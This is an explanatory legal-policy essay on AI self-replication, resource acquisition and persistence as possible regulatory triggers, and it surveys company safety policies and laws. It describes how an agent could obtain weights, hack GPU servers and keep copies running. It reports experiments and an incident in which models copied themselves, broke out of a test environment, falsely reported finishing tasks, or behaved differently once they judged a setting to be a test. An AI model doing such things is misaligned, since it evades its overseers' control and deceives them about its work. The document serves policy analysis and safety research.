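# Autonomous Replication and Resource Acquisition by AI as Legal Triggers

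## How an AI system could copy itself and keep running

Autonomous replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers without a person directing the steps. Discussions of it usually also cover resource acquisition and persistence. Resource acquisition means earning, buying or stealing money, computing power or accounts. Persistence means staying in operation over time, including after someone tries to shut the system down. A system with all of these abilities could keep running after its developer and users no longer wanted it to. Researchers therefore treat replication as one route to loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot direct or stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reserve that term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk, Koivula and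 colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, require only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

The ability matters to lawyers because a statute could require that once a model can replicate, its developer must report the fact, guard the model more closely or hold it back from release. Anthropic and OpenAI both included the ability in earlier versions of their safety policies and later demoted it, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Anyone drafting such a statute has to know what a copy consists of and what it takes to make one.

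### What a copy consists of

A trained language model is stored as a file containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), is about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

A file of model weights does nothing until a program loads it into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) and uses it to answer requests. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it produces only text. To act, the model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the parts of a simple harness: a fixed text that precedes every call to the model, code that carries out the tool calls the model writes, and code that turns its replies into usable answers.

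A working copy needs the weights, a harness, inference software and a computer with enough GPU memory. Without the harness, the model sits idle because nothing prompts it. If the weights are missing, the harness can still call a model over the internet, but the model's provider can stop the copy from running by closing an account. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly counts a replica as complete only when it includes the weights, the application code and the runtime environment.

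Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research give prices for the hardware. The 119-gigabyte model runs on two H100 processors, which cloud companies rent for a combined $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller models in the same family run on a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. Over a 30-day month, that comes to roughly $3,600 to $5,800 for the larger model and $720 to $1,440 for a smaller one. Someone has to pay this cost or have it imposed on them through theft.

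Whether such a copy is the same agent is less settled. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, points out that an agent with coherent goals may consist of more than its weights, since its memory and context may also be part of it. On that view, a copy of the weights alone could be a different agent.

### The four parts, and an agent that attempts them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the most widely used breakdown of autonomous replication in *RepliBench*, a set of tests. *RepliBench* divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, replicating onto computers, and persisting. AISI's researchers identified these parts using fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and works backwards to the conditions it depends on.

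Suppose a small import firm rents a server with two GPUs, installs an open-weight model and a harness, and uses the resulting agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent has an email account, a small budget and free use of its server. One day, for whatever reason, it starts to set up a second copy of itself elsewhere.

The invoice agent first needs a machine, and so it needs resources. It could spend the firm's budget, sell services online, persuade someone to send money, or steal. AISI's tasks for this part include opening a cloud account, which involves email and text-message checks, and passing a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity check that banks and some cloud companies make before opening an account. In AISI's 2025 tests, the models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency well but failed the identity check outright, though AISI expected better image generators to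 change that. The agent could also break into a computer that already has GPUs. Air and colleagues tested that route, which requires no payment or identity check.

The agent next needs the model's weights, which are easy to get if the model is open. The file is on the server where the agent runs, and if the agent can't copy it from there, it can download the same model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents in the Palisade experiment did so without any prompting. If the model is closed, the weights are in the developer's data centre, and the agent's harness only exchanges messages with the model. To copy itself, the agent would have to self-exfiltrate, which means moving its own weights, without permission, out of the place where they are held. Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which could not reach their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. Anyone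 who drafts a rule without distinguishing open from closed models will misjudge how hard this step is.

The agent must then put the pieces together on the new machine. It transfers the file, installs the inference software, starts it, checks that the model answers, and launches the harness with a copy of its instructions. Many attempts fail at this stage. In Palisade's runs with the 119-gigabyte model, excluding refusals, 64 per cent gained full control of the target machine, but only 19 per cent ended with a replica that answered requests. One of AISI's tasks sets a harder test by also checking whether the copy can make another copy.

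Persistence starts to matter when the firm notices an odd bill and wipes the first server. The second copy survives only if it can pay next month's rent (or stay hidden on a stolen machine), restart after a crash, keep its logins and avoid being noticed by the hardware's owner. AISI tests part of this by asking models to build a control system for a network of machines. Experiments have produced much less evidence about persistence than about copying. Palisade's longest chain, in which a model spread across four machines on three continents, lasted 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers ended it, so it didn't test whether a copy could last through a monthly billing cycle.

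AISI says that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but cautions that a model that passes each one separately might still fail to complete them in sequence.

### Being able and being inclined

The story doesn't explain why the invoice agent would try to copy itself. Capability is what a model can do if it tries, and propensity is how likely it is to try. The Palisade figures show why the distinction matters. The researchers ordered the 119-gigabyte model to break into a machine and install itself there. It refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working replica in 9 of the other 47. Air and colleagues were measuring capability, so they excluded the refusals and reported a success rate of 19 per cent (9 of 47). With refusals included, the rate is 7 per cent (9 of 124), which is closer to what a person would have got by giving the order once, in wording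 drawn at random from the researchers' prompts. Neither figure measures how often the model would try to copy itself unasked, since every run began with an instruction to do so.

The main argument for expecting AI systems to copy themselves unasked is an old one, summarised by Uuk and colleagues: an agent that pursues almost any objective firmly enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these all help with the objective. Copying is a good way for an agent to preserve itself. *How to Count AIs* gives a reason for doubt, since an agent's goals may concern only itself, in which case a copy's success would not help it. Air and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 AISI had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its tests, even as measured ability rose. Other researchers have elicited attempts by setting up situations that invite them.

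The distinction leads to two threat models, a computer security term for accounts of who might do harm and how. In the first, a person releases a replicating agent on purpose, much as criminals release a computer worm. The model's propensity hardly matters here, because the person supplies the motive and, if the model is open-weight, can also train away its refusals. In the second, the rogue case, the agent acts on its own initiative, so it needs the inclination as well as the ability. If it runs on a closed frontier model, it also needs to get the weights out and find much more hardware to run them on. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as the more immediate danger, and their results support this view, since every model that copied its own weights in their tests is free to download.

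For a lawyer, the practical difference is that someone is to blame for a deliberate release. Such a release can still count as autonomous replication. In the three-continent chain, for example, a person typed one prompt, and no one directed the steps after that.

Real events do not always fit either description. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would raise their scores. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the agents worked across many temporary virtual computers and kept the attack going by moving its infrastructure from one online service to another. The models acquired resources and persisted briefly without being asked to, while pursuing a task people had set. Booth does not describe any copying of weights in the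 break-in. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects the "rogue AI" reading and argues that self-serving hype about the breach pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

### Why many copies are harder to stop than one

An operator can stop a single agent by switching off a server or cancelling an account. Once copies run on machines that belong to different people in different countries, no single action stops them all, and investigators must disable every copy because any survivor can replicate again. The chance of doing so falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If investigators find and disable each copy with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the rest, their chance of getting all of 100 copies is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 copies, it is less than one in 20,000.

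Replication can also be much faster than detection. Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. The copies may also be hard to spot, because the agents chose different transfer methods and set-ups, and a GPU server running a language model is not unusual in a data centre. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that no party has the authority to order a shutdown across everyone's machines, and that the copies' actions may still be traced to the organisation that first deployed the agent, which may believe it retired the agent long ago.

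These worries are somewhat overstated. The 99 per cent calculation assumes that the copies are independent, but they share the same weights and behave similarly, so anyone who learns to recognise one can more easily recognise the others. Copies also need GPUs. Air and colleagues concede that few internet-facing servers have suitable ones, and they think the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding machines that have them and are also vulnerable. Their targets were easy, each with a single planted weakness and no defences.

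### Where the idea came from

The concept took its present form in 2023 at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied whether agents could acquire resources, create copies of themselves and adapt to novel challenges in the wild. They called this set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They assessed the model together with its scaffolding, an older word for the harness, and did not require escape from a developer's computers, since a model can get loose in other ways. AISI's later breakdown does not list adaptation separately, but a system that persists for long has presumably had to adapt.

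Researchers considered a threshold from the start. In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post written in a personal capacity, one of the group's researchers explained that earlier tests had shown certain agents to be safe because they failed simple tasks. The post tried to sketch the point at which an agent would stop being safe in this respect. The researcher asked readers whether the proposed tasks set that point too early or too late, a question that drafters of legal triggers still face.

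In 2024 METR followed with its account of "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The emphasis had shifted from what one agent can do in a test to what many agents might do in the real world.

### What a legal trigger is

A trigger is a fact that, once established, brings a legal duty into force. For example, a business must register for sales tax once its turnover exceeds a set figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that such thresholds in AI law are meant to place heavier obligations on some entities without burdening the rest. It adds that a useful threshold is a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what can be measured.

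So far, the compromise in designing legal triggers has heavily favoured ease of measurement. The best-known triggers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. As Ansari (2026) sets out in *Beyond Training*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, it doesn't change once training ends, and measuring it requires no dangerous experiments.

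The threshold also measures training effort, which is an increasingly poor guide to ability. Ansari notes that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design may take only 10^24 in another that uses more computing power for inference. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

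A trigger based on ability would address the feared risk directly, because the duty would begin when a model can replicate, however little its developer spent on training. But that ability has to be established by testing, and it can change after release. A better harness can enable a model to replicate months later with no change to its weights, and the person who writes that harness may have no connection with the developer. Test results also depend on how much computing power the agent is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps changes both the measured ability and the apparent pace of progress. Models' behavior during testing can also distort the results. In the *RepliBench* runs, AISI saw some models falsely report finishing tasks they had never begun, and others refuse to continue after identifying the setting as a simulation.

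The two kinds of trigger can work in sequence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power as a first filter to select models for notification and closer evaluation, then using the evaluation to help decide which safeguards apply. This avoids testing every small model for replication. But it would miss any model that is good at copying itself and was trained with little computing power, so the threshold would have to be low.

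An event can also trigger legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure. Booth instead blames the law's harm requirement, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Either condition alone would keep the law from covering an AI system that replicated quietly and competently until it had caused severe harm.

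## Where rules and company policies already mention self-replication

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each once listed replication among the abilities that would require added safeguards, and each has since removed it. Legislators, who took up the subject later, cite replication or a model's evasion of control as an example of the danger, but they base legal duties on other criteria, usually training compute and company revenue.

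### Anthropic: trigger, checkpoint, omission

The clearest trigger so far is in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), a public commitment to match safeguards to a model's abilities. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on laboratory biosafety levels, and placed Anthropic's models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". Anthropic defined that phrase as passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task.

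Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to guard its weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if experts tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe. If a model met the threshold before the security was ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

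Only one of the five placeholder tasks Anthropic listed involved copying: the model had to spread an agent across undefended machines on a closed test network. Each copy of the agent got its answers from Anthropic's servers, so the task did not involve copying the model's weights. The other tasks included adding a feature to web software and retraining a small open model. A model could have reached ASL-3 by passing three tasks that involved no copying. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected in *Responsible Scaling* that the pass mark is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

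Anthropic thought a model at this level was unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple security around its own weights. It deliberately set the threshold low to leave a margin before the level it feared. It provisionally placed that level at ASL-4, where a model could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed the trigger to a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get further evaluation, and Anthropic would speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would not automatically apply. The new test was whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, an ability Anthropic regarded as a possible precursor to replication or to automated AI research. According to the change log, Anthropic had wanted some threshold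 in place while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer thought that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, called for ASL-3.

Writing the tests into the policy had also caused trouble. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recounts that its testers replaced the placeholder tasks with better ones, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. This problem arose after about a year, even though the company could change the policy whenever its board agreed. A legislature that listed test tasks in a statute would face the same problem and take much longer to fix it.

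Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, drops the checkpoint too. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic argues for the rewrite on two grounds, neither specific to replication. The main one is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models that do not exist yet.

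Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, is more specific. It lists self-exfiltration as one of eight routes by which a model might sabotage the company or others. Anthropic thinks that even if Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, got its weights out, found computers and kept running, it would be less likely to cause catastrophic or irreversible harm this way than by most of the other routes, such as tampering with safety research from the inside. The escaped model might well run out of money or break down. Anthropic also suggests that catching a model in the attempt could reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add.

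Palisade's experiments give some reason to doubt this view. In tests that Air and colleagues published three months later, the same Claude model set up a working replica, using Qwen's weights, in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. But Palisade supplied the vulnerable machine and its processors, and its results are compatible with Anthropic's expectation that the difficulty would come afterwards, when the copy has to fund itself.

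The change matters more for other developers than for Anthropic, which already keeps its strongest models under ASL-3 protections because of what they know about biology and chemistry. Removing the replication trigger took few safeguards away from those models. If another company copied the current policy and its model was good at replicating but poor at biology, the company would not have this other reason to protect it.

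### OpenAI: from tracked to researched

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, covered replication under a tracked category called model autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 the company split the category. AI self-improvement stayed tracked, so OpenAI measures it before each major release and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a research category. OpenAI studies this threat and works on ways to measure it, but has set no level of ability at which it must hold back a release.

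OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its self-replication category as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative. The definition is very narrow, because severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also excludes anything that relies on abilities from a tracked category, such as cybersecurity. An agent that replicates by hacking, as Palisade's did, therefore seems to fall outside the definition, and OpenAI would have to deal with it under its cybersecurity thresholds. The only response the framework lists for replication itself is to make it a tracked category.

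OpenAI's reason is that the threat models "are not yet sufficiently mature". To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which of these criteria replication fails to meet. Measurability is the most likely one, although AISI's *RepliBench*, released the same spring, partly addresses that problem.

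Experts disagreed about the new framework. Some of those Fortune cites praised its stronger emphasis on autonomous replication, even though that ability could no longer delay a release under the new rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the site AI Lab Watch, found the new structure more sensible but called the result "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. It also objected that OpenAI has committed itself to little on safeguards, because it rarely specifies how sure it must be that they work.

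After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, some experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed into one of the company's most dangerous risk categories, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Replication has no Critical level, so if the models had also copied themselves, that alone would not have required OpenAI to do anything.

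### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, described self-replication more precisely than either rival's policy. Its autonomy threshold covered a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The threshold did not mention stolen hardware. If a model had reached it, the company would have considered stronger security and limits on deployment.

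The company removed this threshold when it revised the framework in 2025. The September 2025 version addresses misaligned models through levels of "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control. A model could be very good at renting servers and installing software on them without reaching those levels.

### The European Union

Company frameworks matter to lawyers partly because legislators have built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

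The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most prominent law to mention self-replication. Recital 110 lists risks that international discussions have identified in general-purpose models, including models making copies of themselves, or "self-replicating", and training other models. Courts use recitals, which are part of the preamble, to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties apply to a replicating model only if it already counts as posing systemic risk, which usually depends on its training compute.

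The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the model's level of autonomy and scalability. The Commission could therefore use evidence of replication to designate a model trained with less compute than the threshold. This is the closest any binding text comes to a replication trigger, but designation depends on an official's judgement, and replication would be one of several considerations.

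Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The code defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it names self-replication as one possible source. It also lists self-replication among the abilities to consider when looking for further risks. Signing is voluntary, and a company that declines can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 in other ways. The article binds everyone in its scope, however, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

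Signatories write their own risk tiers, so each company decides whether replication affects a model's tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both the code and the Californian law, repeats the code's definition of loss of control almost exactly but omits self-replication from its list of risk sources. The closest it comes is an example in the highest of three tiers, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". To reach that tier, a model must also outperform the best human experts at most complex projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Qwen3.6-27B, the small open model that spread across three continents in Palisade's longest chain, would fall far below the top tier.

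### American states and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but does not use the word replication. The definition also covers cyberattacks, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, when the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Each act counts only if it could also contribute to harm above the law's threshold for casualties or property damage.

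A closed model that exfiltrated its own weights would fit the first phrase well, but a deliberate release would not. If a user orders an open-weight model to spread, the model is obeying that user, and the developer gave up control when it published the weights. The words about cyberattacks and theft may cover some of these cases, since an agent that breaks into a computer to run on it is committing a cyberattack and arguably theft, but they would not cover an agent that pays for its servers with honestly earned money.

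California's SB 53 mostly imposes duties of disclosure. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives some legal force to promises that were once voluntary. If a developer put a replication threshold in its Californian framework, ignoring the threshold would break the law. But the developer chooses what the framework contains and can amend it later if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic keeps its own policy separate from these obligations and addresses SB 53's definitions in a different compliance document.

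New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, went further than California's law. It counted the "escape" of model weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's text. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

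Congress has not enacted a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a federal testing programme before deployment. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Like California's law, the bill covers models based on their training compute. A model's capabilities matter only once testing begins.

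### China and international statements

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, is more explicit about self-replication than any American text. It warns that AI might in future acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself and seek power over humans. The framework guides companies and drafters of standards but creates no penalties. China's binding measures on generative AI services, in force since 2023, cover matters such as content, training data and users' rights, and do not mention replication.

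Governments have jointly named self-replication once, in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024. In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from models able to evade oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The ministers hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, but that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no agreed threshold.

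### Proposals for a ban

The strictest wording comes from a scientists' statement issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The statement's first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

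The words "be able to" prohibit a capability, so a model could violate the rule without ever having copied itself. Read literally, the rule is already violated by the Qwen models in Palisade's tests. The researchers approved the copying in advance, but they gave no help during the runs, and nothing in the models prevents someone else from giving them the same instruction. A regulator who adopted this wording would have to explain what should happen to model files that anyone can already download.

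The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026, but leaves the choice of prohibitions to them. One example from its organisers is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

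### Which texts bind, and what sets off the duty

Only the EU and Californian laws currently impose legal duties on developers in this area, and New York's will follow in January. None of them makes replication the trigger for those duties. Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's first framework did use replication as a trigger, but both were voluntary and neither version is still in use.

| Text | Role of replication | Legal force |
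|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Trigger for stronger security, or a pause in training | Voluntary; replaced |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Checkpoint leading to more testing | Voluntary; replaced |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Not among the thresholds | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Subject of research | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 | Trigger for considering safeguards | Voluntary; replaced |
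| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Named example of risk | Guides interpretation of binding articles |
| EU code of practice | Named source of loss of control | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding articles |
| California's SB 53 | Covered only as evasion of control, theft or cyberattack | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's approach | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| China's governance framework | Named example of risk | Guidance |
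| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Named example of risk | Political statement |
| Beijing statement and Global Call | Proposed prohibition | None |

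## Defining copying, acquiring resources and persisting

A legislature that wanted to make replication a trigger would first have to define it. The published definitions conflict on whether a copy must contain the original model, whether the system must find its own resources, and whether the copy must survive an attempt to stop it.

### The definitions compared

Kinniment and colleagues set the most demanding standard. A system must autonomously make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, improve itself, and switch to another approach when one fails. They call a system capable "to the extent that" it meets these conditions. That definition suits researchers measuring progress better than a court that needs a yes or no. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, combines nearly the same elements.

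The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires much less. An agent replicates if it deploys a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines or clusters without human supervision. This definition does not involve money, and the deployment would still count if the replica crashed after a minute.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published documents, has a broader definition, which appears on a risk website as PromptRiskDB's *Autonomous replication and adaptation capability*. It requires the system to exfiltrate itself, create and maintain "functional copies or variants", adjust its strategy to conditions and acquire resources, including money to pay for human help. The repository attributes the entry only to "tse2025". This is probably the framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai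 AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, since Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a Brian Tse at Concordia AI. If so, Shanghai AI Laboratory has contributed to two definitions that differ on whether resources matter.

California's criminal law has dealt with self-copying software for more than thirty years. DeGroot's *Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws* (1991) described the criminalisation of "computer contamination" as a recent change. Section 502 of the Penal Code defines a contaminant as computer instructions designed to alter, damage, record or transmit information without its owner's intent or permission (Justia, *CA Penal Code § 502*, 2024). Its examples are viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating". The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2009) used the same words. The definition has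 probably lasted because it depends on purpose and permission rather than on specific techniques, unlike the task list in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

The table also includes the Beijing scientists' red line, from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Source | What the system must copy | Resources | Persistence | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Its own weights and scaffolding | Must make money and obtain computing power | Must recover from failed strategies | Irrelevant |
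| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Itself, on new systems | Must make money and obtain computing power | Must maintain copies and adapt to security measures | Irrelevant |
| MIT entry, from PromptRiskDB | Itself or a variant | Must acquire them, including money | Must maintain the copies | Implied by "self-exfiltrate" |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Weights, code and runtime environment | Not required | Not required | Irrelevant |
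| IDAIS | Itself, or a new system of similar or greater ability | Not required | Not required | Approved and assisted copying is allowed |
| Section 502, from Justia | Computer instructions | Not required | Not required | Must be missing |

### Copying

A definition of copying should ignore where the file of weights came from. An agent running on an open model can transfer its own weights to another machine, or it can download the model's file again, as some of Palisade's agents did. The resulting copies are identical, and a rule that covered only the first method would be easy to avoid.

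Installing a different model is harder to classify. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen agents, so any further copying would depend on Qwen, which succeeded far less often than Claude against the same target. A closed model can therefore start a chain of copying that its successors are much worse at continuing. The Beijing wording would exclude this case if the installed model is clearly weaker, while "variants" in the MIT entry might include it. One reason to include it is that the change of model matters little to a victim if the new agent continues to follow the old one's instructions.

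A copy that consists only of a harness and prompt, and calls a remote model, is less dangerous as long as the model's provider notices it and closes the account. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues attribute to Cohen and others, only a hostile prompt spread between applications that use language models, and each victim's application supplied the model. Air and colleagues treat this as a different threat from a model that copies itself. A drafter should probably do the same, because the remedy is to repair the applications, and restricting the model's developer would do little.

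The words "other machines" are hard to apply to these tests. In Palisade's main experiment, the attacking agent and its target ran in two containers (isolated software environments) on one GPU server. Read literally, a rule about other machines would exclude most of Palisade's runs and include only the chain across separate virtual machines. Shanghai AI Laboratory's test has a similar problem. Its agents ran a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, while an automatic process kept reducing the number of running instances. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* counts replication as achieved once an agent launches one more instance, even inside the shrinking deployment. Completing the task requires a new, separate deployment, but that can be in the same cluster. A Mistral model replicated in every run by the looser measure but never completed the task.

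The Shanghai researchers also said that Claude, GPT and Gemini models had replicated. Those models are closed, so the new instances could have contained only the surrounding software. The report's own definition requires a replica to include the weights, so these instances were not replicas.

Air and colleagues count a copy as successful once it answers requests, and treat copying again as a separate, stricter test. The stricter test matters if the concern is runaway growth, since copies multiply only if each produces more than one successor on average. At the larger Qwen model's success rate of 19 per cent, a copy would need about six tries at suitable targets to average more than one successor (6 × 0.19 = 1.14). At 6 per cent, the rate Palisade measured at the third machine in its container chains, it would need seventeen. But a duty to report an incident should apply as soon as the first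 copy has the weights, software and instructions it would need to repeat the process, because once there is a second generation there are more copies to find.

### Acquiring resources

Kinniment and colleagues count money from either freelance work or cybercrime as an acquired resource. This is sensible for a definition of ability, because a copy runs equally well on a rented or stolen processor. Google DeepMind's old threshold covered only rented hardware, so it would not have counted any of the machines that Palisade's agents broke into.

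A requirement to make money leaves a different gap, because an agent can get a computer without earning anything. It could break into a GPU server, use a free trial or persuade a stranger to lend it a machine. The invoice agent from the first section could rent a second server from its existing budget. A copy needs computing power, so a drafter can define the resource element as obtaining a computer and treat money as one way to get it. This definition would rightly exclude an agent that only earns money, since businesses already use software to trade and sell.

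How the system got the computer matters more once legal responsibility is at issue. California's Section 502 makes it an offence to use "computer services", including computer time and storage, knowingly and without permission. The maximum penalties rise when the value of the services passes $950 or the owner spends more than $5,000 checking for damage. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, running the larger Qwen model on two stolen processors would reach $950 in five to eight days. The owner's spending could pass $5,000 sooner. The law therefore already allows heavier penalties for longer thefts of computing power, although its drafters did not have AI systems in mind.

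### Persisting

A drafter who defines persistence needs to specify what the system must survive. Kinniment and colleagues included a task in which the agent had to write a script that would restart it whenever its virtual machine restarted, which ordinary server software routinely does. A stricter definition could require a copy to outlast investigators who are looking for it, but no published experiment has tested that.

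In the tests in between, the agent faces only mild opposition. In the Shanghai experiment, the opposition was a routine process for saving resources, and the researchers had told the agent that its main mission was to keep its service available, so an agent that worked around the process was following its instructions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a planned replacement. The researchers placed a system update file where an older agent was running, and the agent copied itself to another device although no one had told it to replicate. No one tried to switch off the copy in either experiment.

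Some lawmakers would treat resistance to shutdown as a concern in its own right. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill in Congress, lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. That covers an agent that blocks an order to stop, but a copy on someone else's machine could keep running without blocking anything, because the order may never reach it.

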